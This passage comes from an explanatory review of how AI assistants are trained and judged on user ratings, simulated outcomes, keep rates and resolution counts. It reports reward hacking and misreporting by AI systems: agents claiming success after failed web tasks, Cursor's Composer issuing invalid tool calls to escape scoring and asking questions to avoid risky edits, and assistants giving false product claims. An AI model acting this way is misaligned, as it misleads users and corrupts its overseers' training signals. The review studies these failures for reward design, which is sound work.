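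The researchers gave participants a set of requirements to shop with, and used only ten scenarios with replies written in advance. The 100 people who tested each assistant were reacting to a small number of different conversations, so the reported p-values, such as 0.00000004 for the second rating, overstate how certain the result is. The requirements were also easy to check, such as whether a television has 8K, whereas someone who took advice on choosing a university course may still not know years later whether it was right.

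### Why a poor simulator can help

Companies can't always wait for real outcomes, and they can't ethically let people make bad purchases just to collect ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes, and the simulator is sometimes wrong. They argue that its mistakes matter less than they seem to, because the mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

In the example above, suppose the simulator gets the television's resolution wrong 20% of the time, at random. The false claim then earns an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. This is a smaller penalty than the −1 it would get from an error-free simulator, but still worse than the 0 for the honest answer. Any simulator that is right more than half the time would rank the honest answer higher. Random mistakes like these add noise to the training but don't give the assistant a reason to mislead anyone.

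Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the large simulator with the small Llama 2 model that the assistant was based on. The small model simulated outcomes less accurately, and average utility with standard RLHF fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 with immediate ratings.

The argument fails if the simulator makes the same mistake every time. If it wrongly treats every television from one brand as having 8K, the assistant can get a high reward by recommending that brand to everyone who wants 8K. Although the assistant's wording doesn't affect the mistake, the customer's choice of product does, and the assistant influences that choice. In their review, Gupta and Joshi found the same difference among faulty verifiers, where random errors did little damage and predictable ones ruined the training.

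The argument also fails if the simulator treats the assistant's claims in the conversation as true. A company might well cause this by accident if it gives a language model the whole chat and asks what probably happened next. If the assistant has said that the television has 8K, the model may describe a delighted customer watching films in 8K. The assistant's claims would then affect w as well as b, and the rating would be a foresight rating again.

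Some outcomes are also too complicated to simulate. For example, a list of features can show whether a television has 8K, but not whether a person should change careers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss long chains of causes and that harder cases will need simulations adapted to them.

Even an accurate simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues give a limit for what a rater can miss by stopping too early. Suppose each later step counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is less than 1, and R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step. After N steps of hindsight, the consequences still to come can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

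γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1 (so R = 2), this limit is 18 for a rating with no hindsight, 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. These are worst cases, and most of the harm from a bad purchase is obvious on the first day. But the formula shows why a rating given a week later is better than one given at the end of the chat, and why even a week can be too soon to reveal a slow-acting mistake.

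### Correcting for what the rater could not see

The customer in Liang and colleagues' shop couldn't see the result because it hadn't happened yet. In Lang and colleagues' software example, the installation had already failed, but the rater saw only a log with the error messages removed. The effect on the rating is much the same, and Lang and colleagues' *overestimation error* measures it in both cases. This error is the amount by which the believed value exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. For the false 8K claim, the customer believes the visit is worth 0.8 when it is worth −1, so the error is 1.8.

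Lang and colleagues call hiding failures "deceptive inflation". A policy meets their definition if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best possible policy and also looks better to the rater. The assistant trained on immediate ratings probably does. A rater who sees the full result makes no overestimation error, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to cause one. It also has no reason to waste effort proving that it did the work, which is the other fault they describe, "overjustification".

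If trainers can't show raters the result, they could try to correct the ratings. They would need to know what the rater saw and what the rater would conclude from it, and could then infer from the ratings what the rater wants. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of their software examples. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. The corrected method found it in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck.

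The failed installation is more informative than the successful ones, because when the installation works, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages. Ratings of successful installations therefore show only how much the rater values these two cases on average, not how much the rater would mind the missing error messages. Collecting more ratings can't separate the two cases, because every rater sees the same log.

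The correction also depends on knowing how raters form their beliefs, which varies from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about this cause only small errors when the ratings contain enough information, but a company would usually struggle to check whether they do. Lang and colleagues mention a more practical option of combining many cheap ratings from people with a limited view and a few expensive ones from people who can see everything.

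### Website agents rated twice

Unlike a shop assistant, which only gives advice, a *computer-use agent* operates a web browser and can order food, send emails or book rooms. Its users are especially likely to misjudge the result because they often see only the agent's final message. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked simulated users to rate such agents before and after seeing what had changed on the website.

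The benchmark, released in October 2026, has 74 tasks. In 38, the agent finds information on live websites. In the other 36, it acts on copies of real sites, and a program checks the final state of the site. A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, plays 44 invented people, such as an expert who wants every detail or a retired person on a modest income. Each simulated user asks for a task in their own words and answers the agent's questions. The agent sees the original instruction only in a separate set of attempts, where it receives that instruction unchanged.

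Li and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On average, the models met 68.9% of the requirements when they received the original instruction and 44.1% when a simulated user made the request.

The simulated user first rates the agent at delivery, based on the conversation, the final message and the web pages left open. If the agent's actions change a site, the user then sees what changed and rates the agent again. The models failed 800 of the action tasks that simulated users requested. The users judged 56% of these failed tasks to be done at delivery, and 27% after checking the site. Seeing the result therefore roughly halved what this report calls the false positive rate, though the comparison isn't exact because the later ratings cover only the tasks that change a site.

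The later ratings were also better at distinguishing success from failure. Counting ties as half, a randomly chosen completed action had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one 62% of the time at delivery and 76% of the time after the check, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Stops that the user asked for

The program that checks the site counts some attempts as failures even though the agent did what the user wanted. For example, a user might ask for a draft of an email and plan to send it personally. The original instruction was to send the email, so an agent that only writes the draft fails the check.

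Li and colleagues looked for such cases among 343 failed actions where the same model had succeeded with the original instruction. In 138 of them, the agent had correctly stopped because the user had asked for a draft, wanted to review the work or planned to finish it personally. For the other 205, they recorded whether the agent's closing message matched what had happened.

| Type of failed action | Attempts | Judged done at delivery | Judged done after checking |
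|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped as the user had asked | 138 | 62% | 7% |
| Other failure, inaccurate closing message | 75 | 55% | 33% |
| Other failure, accurate closing message | 130 | 41% | 24% |

When the user had asked the agent to stop, the rating at delivery was the better measure. The average score fell from 3.69 to 1.86 out of 5 after the simulated user checked the result, although the agent had followed the user's wishes. The simulated user still had the original instruction to send the email, and lowered its rating when the site showed that nobody had sent it. Li and colleagues therefore use the rating at delivery to measure whether the agent served the user, and the later rating to check the result against the original goal.

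The 205 other failures give a fairer estimate of the effect of checking the result. Simulated users judged 46% of them done at delivery and 27% after the check. Seeing the result still corrected many mistaken judgments, but fewer than the headline figures of 56% and 27% suggest, because some users who changed their minds had been right the first time.

Failed actions scored higher at delivery when the closing message was inaccurate (3.47) than when it was accurate (3.13). The two groups may have involved different kinds of failure, so the message may not have caused the whole gap. But if an agent can gain a third of a point by reporting success after a failure, training on delivery ratings would push it to do so. Models already differ greatly in how often they misreport failures. Among the 343 failed actions, the closing message was inaccurate in 6% of Claude Opus 5.5's failures, 14% of GPT-6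 Astra's and 39% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's.

A company that asks for ratings after the user sees the result should therefore also record what the user asked for at the time. If the user had asked the agent to wait before sending an email, the question "Is the email sent?" would penalise the agent for complying. The form could avoid this by asking "Did the assistant do what you asked, and stop where you asked it to?", which a user looking at an unsent draft could answer correctly.

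### Completed tasks and unhappy users

Some attempts that fully succeeded according to the checks still received low ratings. Simulated users' requests led to 646 full successes, counting both actions and searches for information. Only 62.7% of these received the top rating at delivery, and 25.9% received 3 or lower. When the agent worked from the original instruction, 84.1% of full successes received the top rating.

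Part of the reason is that the checks cover only the original task. A user may have added a budget, asked for a short answer or wanted a particular kind of hotel, and an agent can ignore all of this and still pass. A low rating may then more accurately reflect whether the user got what they needed. The checks can also miss parts of the original task. In one case, the user wanted the agent to send a group of friends a link to a cheap place to stay. The agent admitted that it hadn't sent the link but still passed, because the program checked only the search settings.

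The simulated users' ratings are not fully reliable. One simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer to a freelancer. Two agents both stopped before sending it, and the user gave one a 5 and the other a 2. When two people rated a selection of the same attempts, each gave the same score as the simulated user in only about 37% of cases at delivery. Their scores were within one point of the simulated user's in nearly 80% of cases at delivery and about 65% after the check. Random disagreements tend to cancel out over hundreds of attempts, so the overall fall in mistaken approvals is probably real. But the size of the fall could be quite different among real users, particularly since they often don't check at all.

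### Satisfaction with voice assistants

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), a study of voice assistants, found a much closer relationship between satisfaction and results than these studies, which might suggest that the two have little to do with each other until users have seen the results. In the voice assistant study, 776 people each talked to one of seven AI models for up to ten minutes and then rated it from 1 to 6. In 284 of the conversations, the person had a practical task, such as booking a flight or posting on social media in a simulated account, and a program recorded the share of steps that the assistant completed. Task progress and overall satisfaction had a correlation of 0.87.

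Gan and colleagues calculated this correlation from seven pairs of averages, one pair of progress and satisfaction for each model. The best model completed 67.7% of the steps and had an average satisfaction of 4.80, while the worst completed 30.1% and averaged 2.50. Models that did more of the work generally had happier users. The averages don't show whether, among people using the same model, those whose task succeeded were much more satisfied than those whose task failed, which is the comparison that matters most for training.

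Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual ratings, because averaging removes most of the differences between people. In the same study, users' ratings of how effectively the assistant helped with their task correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.96 across the seven model averages, but at 0.78 across individual conversations. For ratings of how natural the assistant sounded, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.63. If measured progress follows the same pattern, its correlation with satisfaction in individual conversations is well below 0.87.

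Seven models is also a very small sample. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.87 from seven points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.98. Satisfaction also didn't always rise with the share of steps completed. GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview completed 55.7% of the steps and had an average satisfaction of 3.52, while Qwen3-Omni completed 36.6% and scored 3.73. The difference in satisfaction is small enough to be chance, but the first model clearly didn't score higher for completing more steps. Its users often complained of audio glitches and a voice that kept changing, which may have lowered its ratings despite its better results.

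In the individual ratings, though, overall satisfaction followed perceived effectiveness and answer quality more closely than naturalness, even though a robotic way of speaking was the most common complaint, appearing in 43% of the comments that expressed dissatisfaction. This is encouraging for anyone who wants satisfaction to reflect results, because people evidently gave more weight to whether they thought the assistant had helped them than to its manner.

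Two features of the experiment probably strengthened the link between ratings and real results. During the practical tasks, a live panel showed which steps the assistant had completed, so participants didn't have to rely on the assistant's account. They also earned an extra dollar if the task succeeded, which gave them a reason to watch the panel and to be annoyed by failure. Their ratings were therefore closer to Liang and colleagues' second rating than to the first. Researchers could measure the panel's contribution by repeating the experiment with it hidden from half of the participants.

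## Coding assistants trained on what users do next

Programmers often have something like that live panel, because they can run an assistant's code and see whether it works. They then keep the code, change it, undo it or write back to complain, and a company can log these actions and treat them as ratings without asking anyone to fill in a form. Few users click hearts or thumbs, but almost every coding request leads to one of these actions.

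### Accepted suggestions

The simplest version is autocomplete, where the editor suggests some code and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, trained a model on these choices. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

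0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent unless p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer that they would have rejected.

Acceptance rate alone is a poor target. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early attempt at reinforcement learning instead padded the code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

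### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then checks the new version for regressions on its own benchmarks and releases it if the results are good. Because the cycle is short, the rewards nearly always come from people using the version being trained, not an older one that behaved differently.

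*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Cursor's Heule and Katz, explains two measures the company uses to compare versions of the software around its models. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether the user was satisfied. Cursor treats pasting in an error report as a reliable sign of failure and moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success.

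In a live test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these results for its own product and gave no starting rates, sample size or margin of error. The shorter wait may also explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Like OpenAI's live test of GPT-4o, this test measured the same kind of user reactions used in training, so it isn't independent evidence that the code got better.

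### Two gaps in the reward

Jackson and colleagues also report two ways in which Composer earned better rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples received no score. Composer began issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

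Cursor calls these broken calls deliberate, but training can produce them even if the model doesn't plan them. Each failed attempt at a hard task makes similar attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, replies that escape scoring become more likely. In an invented example, success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at a task 20% of the time. A real attempt then averages −0.6, while a broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so a broken call now scores −1 and the real attempt is the better choice.

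The second gap involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer couldn't be penalised for code it never wrote, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit was risky. Autocomplete also earns 0 for doing nothing, but that is sensible because nobody has asked for a suggestion, whereas a Composer user has asked for the work. Because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions never became a disadvantage, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but does not explain the change.

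A simple penalty for questions could do harm, because coding agents in ordinary use seem to ask too few. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. A better reward might credit a question only if the user keeps the edit that eventually follows.

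Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get things done, and that each attempt is in effect a bug report. Their argument is convincing for the two faults they describe, which both left obvious traces in Cursor's data, but less so for code that looks right and fails a month later, because the user who would report the bug has already accepted the edit.

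### Why code stays

Users may keep code because it works or because they haven't checked it. As with the invented assistants in the first section, if a share s of edits is good, and users notice and undo a share n of the bad ones, they keep 1 − n(1 − s) of all edits. With s at 70% and n at 50%, they keep 85%. A rise of 2.28% would bring this to about 87%. The model could achieve that by making 74% of its edits good, or by writing bad edits that users notice only 44% of the time.

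SWE-chat contains some evidence that users can keep code without checking it carefully. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that users saved to the project, 65.0% of the agent's output survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded changes and 0.15 in the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues suggest that vibe coders may have received better-targeted code or may have looked less closely. The two groups also worked on different tasks, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Even the higher rate is only about one weakness per 2,000 lines, so the share of code kept would hardly have changed if users had removed every affected line.

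People also supervise less as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code act without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after 750 uses. They may still check the finished code, but a keep rate doesn't show whether they tested an edit before keeping it.

Some faults take months to appear. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months. Lines written by agents lasted about as long as lines written by people, but bug fixes changed them at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the people's. Projects that accepted more code without review had more trouble with agents' code. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting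 an edit, long before most of these bug fixes are made.

The 49% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 112%. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reran the analysis on other data and found that the result depended on how they classified the reason for each change. Code by one agent, Devin, could appear to last for more or less time than human code, depending on choices such as how to track a line and whether to count lines or whole contributions. A company's keep rate must depend on similar choices, including how long the company waits before checking and whether renaming a variable counts as a change.

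### What a complaint adds

A complaint can tell a company that an answer was wrong and also what was wrong with it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this information helps language models correct answers. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Language models then revised the answers, either on their own or with simulated feedback explaining how to fix the error. The feedback raised the share of repaired answers from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. Even a message saying only that the answer was wrong raised the share by 3 to 10 percentage points. With complaints from real conversations, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small one's from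 26% to 53%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and had another language model judge which revision was better. For the real complaints, the judge chose the repaired answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In the rest it preferred the faulty answer or called a tie. These two figures are rough because the automatic check for whether an answer had been repaired agreed poorly with human annotators. Agreement was good on the planted errors, but the judge still chose the large model's repaired answer only 54.6% of the time. It seemed to favour changes of style over corrections. A company that uses such a judge to decide which complaints to learn from could discard those that would most improve its model.

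Many dissatisfied users never complain. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with AI models and privately noted their reactions to the replies. The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but the messages in the same conversations revealed only 450. Three leading models predicted the private reactions from the conversation, including the user's next message where there was one. Their predictions averaged 2.54 for similarity to the real reactions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Writing notes may have made people more critical than usual, but a company that reads only messages probably misses a lot of dissatisfaction.

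### Thanks that are not a verdict

A different error occurs when a company mistakes politeness for success. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 runs in which a small language model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Some runs lasted a simulated year. Most used WebShop, an artificial online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request.

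In some runs, Kongsilp judged the shopping model by the true outcome, and in others the model judged itself. Kongsilp also built a separate model to judge it from the simulated user's reaction. This model received the request, the user's words and the kind of action the user took next, but never the result. The nightly training didn't change the separate model, so the shopping model could influence its judgments only through the user.

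Kongsilp built three versions of the reader. The first two only scored how satisfied a reaction sounded. The third version starts by checking whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. "Ok, that works" is one, and it counts as a success. The shopping model learns nothing from sarcasm, grudging acceptance, silence, thanks for trying, or users moving on without comment, because none of these is a clear verdict. Cursor, by contrast, treats moving on as strong evidence of success.

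The model's scores started at about 13 to 15 out of 100. The table gives averages after 14 days.

| What chose the lessons | Simulated user | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain | 14.2 |
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
| First reader | Plain | 39.7 |
| Second reader | Often polite or vague | 22.5 |
| Third reader | Often polite or vague | 45.1 |

When the model judged itself, it improved to 55 in the first week and then lost most of the gain. With the second reader, two of the five runs reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night. In those three, the reader had accepted one to three attempts in which the model bought nothing and the user thanked it warmly for trying. There were so few lessons that night that these attempts taught the model to stop buying things, and it never recovered.

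The third reader mistook polite complaints and give-ups for success 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the second. Four of its five runs stood at 53 to 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after one misread give-up. The other four then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. The reader was so strict that it accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when acceptance depended on the true outcome. Kongsilp suspects that this scarcity matters but hasn't tested it.

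Larger systems may be less fragile. The shopping model had only 0.6 billion parameters and mainly learned to complete a purchase. Kongsilp also scripted the user's behaviour and designed the third reader after seeing the second one fail. Cursor trains on so much data that one misread message could hardly matter, but if its language model regularly mistook polite exits for satisfaction, more data would not correct the error.

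Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help when the users don't know whether the task succeeded. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. The third reader understood the customers correctly, and their thanks were sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger of two models, learning from those conversations, fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4% in 30 days. It also fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes, so the failures accepted as successes don't explain the whole decline. On airline tasks, which it practised under both training signals, it finished at 35% when trained on the true outcome and 2% when trained on the customers' reactions.

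## Customer-support agents judged by resolved conversations

Kongsilp's simulated customers could not see the agent's database, so they thanked it after it had failed. A company that sells support software could count the problems its agent resolves instead of relying on thanks or satisfaction scores. The software company Intercom does this with Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses, and has tied Fin's price to the count.

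### When Fin counts a conversation as resolved

Vendors of customer-support agents report several rates. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide for buyers, defines the *deflection rate* as the share of queries that never reach a human agent, and the *containment rate* as the share of conversations with the AI that end without a hand-off to staff. Neither rate distinguishes customers who got help from those who gave up. A *resolution rate* is meant to, but the guide warns that most vendors use their own AI to decide which conversations were resolved, and that a vendor charging per resolution earns money each time its AI counts one as resolved.

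Whether Fin counts a conversation as resolved depends largely on what the customer does after the last answer. Replying to an Intercom customer's complaint on the company's forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), Intercom's staff explained that the company bills for a resolution when a customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. It doesn't bill if the customer clicks "Get more help" or writes back asking for a person. According to a later thread on the same forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a conversation counts if the customer confirms that the answer helped or stops replying. If the customer later reopens the same conversation, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period.

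This rule treats customers who give up as successes, just as counting repeat calls does at a call centre. In a survey, those customers could at least say the answer was useless.

The first section's formula for "Was it solved?" also applies here, with asking for more help in place of noticing a failure. If Fin solves 60% of problems and customers ask for more help after half of its failures, the reported resolution rate is 80%. The rate would rise to 90% if Fin solved 80% of problems, or if reaching a person became so awkward that customers asked for more help after only a quarter of the failures. Businesses have their own reasons not to make it awkward to reach a person, but the rate alone wouldn't show which change had raised it.

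### Nine unsolved tickets out of sixteen

In four weeks, Fin took part in 40 of bosbeest's support tickets and marked 16 (40%) as resolved. When bosbeest read those 16, 9 were not solved. That leaves 7 solved tickets out of 40, or 17.5%. The post gives 12.5%, which would mean 5 solved tickets and doesn't fit its other figures. If Intercom billed all 16 resolutions at $0.99 each, the total was $15.84, or about $2.26 per solved problem.

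The complaint was mainly about conversations in which a member of staff had written to the customer after Fin. bosbeest argued that staff would only do this if the problem was still there, yet Intercom still credited Fin with resolving the conversation. Intercom had told customers at an event that a reply from staff would cancel the charge, then said this was a mistake. bosbeest suspected that someone at Intercom feared businesses would abuse the rule. Under that rule, a business could have avoided every charge by sending one short message after each conversation.

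This anecdote comes from one business, and the person complaining also judged the tickets. Even if the 16 tickets were a random sample, 9 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Another Fin user replied in evidueMaker's thread that they had audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful of false resolutions. They blamed most of these on customers who hadn't followed Fin's directions or didn't like a correct answer. Some of those customers presumably still had the problem, so part of the disagreement may be about what "resolved" means.

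### Testing the count against later events

The easiest test is to check what share of "resolved" conversations customers reopen. The Fin guide tells buyers to ask every vendor for this figure at 24 or 48 hours, and describes a high resolution rate with a high reopen rate as relabeled containment.

This test misses customers who return through another channel. If a customer reads Fin's answer, finds that it doesn't work and emails the company three days later, the email starts a new conversation with no link to the first. A reply in evidueMaker's thread explains how a business could find these cases. The business would export the resolved conversations with each customer's email address or account number, export contacts from its email and telephone systems, and match the two by customer. It would then flag any contact within 72 hours, repeat the search for seven days, and read a sample to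 separate old problems from new ones. The thread gives no separate figure for how often customers return this way. evidueMaker was thinking of selling a product to audit such counts, and so had an interest in finding a problem.

Fin can also take actions such as issuing refunds and changing subscriptions. When it does, the business can check its own records instead of relying on Fin's message.

Suppose Fin's reported resolution rate is 70%, or 700 of 1,000 conversations. Customers reopen 40 of those 700, email or call about the same problem after 60 more, and never receive a promised refund after another 20. Excluding these 120 conversations lowers the rate to 58%. The remaining 580 still include some in which the customer gave up. Later account data might reveal some of these, for example if a customer cancels a subscription soon after asking how to fix a fault, although customers also cancel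 for reasons unrelated to support.

### From resolutions to "outcomes"

In March 2026, Intercom changed its pricing to charge for "outcomes", which are completed actions that a business has configured Fin to perform. A full resolution is one kind of outcome, and a planned hand-off to a person can be another. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that Fin had begun to do useful work in conversations that still ended with a person. In a billing dispute, for instance, it might collect the details and update other systems, then hand the case to staff for approval. Intercom earned nothing for this work under the old rule.

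This may be a fairer price for the work, and it removes a reason for Intercom to want Fin to avoid handing customers to staff. But it makes the charge depend less on whether the customer's problem is solved. Even if Fin completes its part of a billing dispute perfectly, the customer may still be waiting for the money a month later.

Intercom gave Fin's average resolution rate as 67% when it announced the change. The undated buyers' guide gives 76% across 12,000 customers. Some of the difference may be real improvement, but the averages cover different groups of businesses, and neither figure comes with a reopen rate.

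### A score without a survey

Intercom also offers a replacement for the satisfaction survey. Its CX Score uses AI to assess the quality of every conversation, so customers don't have to fill in a form. According to the Fin guide, only about 2–8% of conversations get a survey reply. Scoring all of them removes the bias from missing replies. (The guide also puts the score's coverage at five times that of surveys, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, since scoring every conversation would cover at least 12 times as many.)

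The score replaces a few customers' opinions with an AI's judgment of all the conversations. It can detect confusion or repeated questions that a customer never complained about. Unless it also uses later records, it has the same limit as the grader in the earlier refund example, who couldn't tell a refund from a message about one. The guide recommends scoring that is independent of the agent's own assessment, but Intercom makes both the CX Score and Fin. It also encourages businesses to use the score to improve Fin, and repeated adjustments could make an agent better at producing conversations that the scoring model rates as successful.

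### OlaMind: more sessions marked resolved by users

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, let its users decide whether a problem was resolved. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a support model called OlaMind. The researchers collected conversations by human staff with high resolution rates and five-star ratings. They used a language model to infer the reasoning and strategy behind the staff's replies, then trained OlaMind to follow them.

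They then used reinforcement learning, but did not base the reward on resolved conversations. AI judges scored each reply for dialogue quality (including empathy and natural expression), compliance with company policy and correct tool use. Another part of the reward came from a rubric written for each request. In one example, about verifying accounts with an identity card, accuracy has a weight of 5 and a friendly tone 3. The final round of training added penalties for excessive length, risky promises and invented information, with the penalty for invented information weighted three times as heavily as the other main parts of the reward.

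In the live test, ByteDance randomly assigned users to OlaMind or the existing model. The *resolution rate* was the share of sessions that users marked as resolved. The changes below are relative to the existing model.

| Version of OlaMind | Service | Sessions | Change in resolution rate | Change in transfers to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Community support | 5,000 | +11.79% | −2.55% |
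| Final | Community support | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% |
| Imitation only | Livestreams | 17,600 | +8.10% | −1.88% |
| Final | Livestreams | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% |

The final version averaged a 23.67% gain in resolution and 6.6% fewer transfers, which are the paper's headline figures. Gao, Shen and colleagues don't give the starting rates. If these are relative changes and users had previously marked 40% of sessions resolved, they would now mark about 49%.

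A user's mark records only whether the user thought the problem was solved. Users who leave without marking anything presumably don't count as resolved, which makes this measure stricter than Fin's in how it treats silence. But a more likeable agent could also raise the rate by getting more people to click. OlaMind did become more humanlike during training. In a blind test, 47.5% of the imitation-only version's conversations passed as human, compared with 60.5% of the final version's.

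The imitation-only version is a reason for caution, because users' marks evidently can improve after a stage of training that makes a model less reliable about facts. The researchers built OlaMind on three base models, and on a set of difficult conversations this first stage of training made all three invent or misuse information more often. The rate for the best of them rose from 23.7% to 43.9%, while its score for dialogue quality rose from 3.28 to 3.81 out of 5. Yet users in both live tests marked more sessions resolved with the imitation-only version than with the existing model. This doesn't prove that they were rewarding invented answers. The existing model may have been worse than any of the base models, and the training also greatly reduced risky statements, such as promises the company couldn't keep.

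The final version is more convincing because it invented information less often than the base models and had larger gains in the live tests. The drop in transfers to staff is also consistent with more problems being solved, since customers who are still stuck often ask for a person. Checking a sample of the marked sessions against users' accounts a week later would show how much of the 23.67% was real.

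### InteractCS-RL: a simulated customer and a limit on vouchers

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, went further and trained an agent directly on satisfaction scores from simulated customers. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called InteractCS-RL. A language model plays a customer whose food arrived cold, damaged or incomplete. Each customer has a personality and a demand, such as a full refund or just an acknowledgement. The agent can talk to the customer and issue one voucher per conversation. The customer gives a satisfaction score when the conversation ends.

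An agent rewarded only for satisfaction could give everyone a voucher, so the researchers added a cost. The training signal for each turn is

A = Norm(R_O + R_P − λ × I).

R_O, the "outcome" reward, is the customer's final satisfaction. R_P is another language model's score for that turn, based on criteria such as whether the agent gathered enough information before offering compensation. I is 1 if the agent issues a voucher in that turn and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Norm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. The training program raises λ when the agent gives vouchers in more than 30% of conversations and lowers it when the rate falls.

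Suppose a voucher would raise satisfaction from 0.6 to 0.8 and leave R_P unchanged. Offering the voucher earns the agent more reward when λ is below 0.2. Above that, the agent does better to withhold it and find another way to satisfy the customer.

The table shows results for the smaller of two models, with 7 billion parameters, on the harder set of customers.

| Training | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
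|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.5% | 2.13 |
| InteractCS-RL without a penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| InteractCS-RL with a fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| InteractCS-RL with an adjustable penalty | 30.8% | 2.74 |

Vouchers became much rarer even without the penalty, probably in part because the turn-by-turn judge already marked down early compensation. The adjustable penalty brought the voucher rate close to the 30% limit. Satisfaction was also higher with this penalty than without it, which is surprising because an agent that can give more vouchers should find it easier to please people. The penalty may have taught the agent better ways of handling complaints, but the difference of 0.14 could also be chance. Each test used 80 simulated customers and the researchers repeated it three times, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for the best model.

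Gao, Zhang and colleagues call satisfaction the outcome, but the simulation has no food or restaurant, so a voucher is the only way to put anything right. In one example, a customer only wants a cold pudding reported to the restaurant. The agent promises to report it and the customer leaves, but there is no report to check because the simulation's only actions are "talk" and "voucher".

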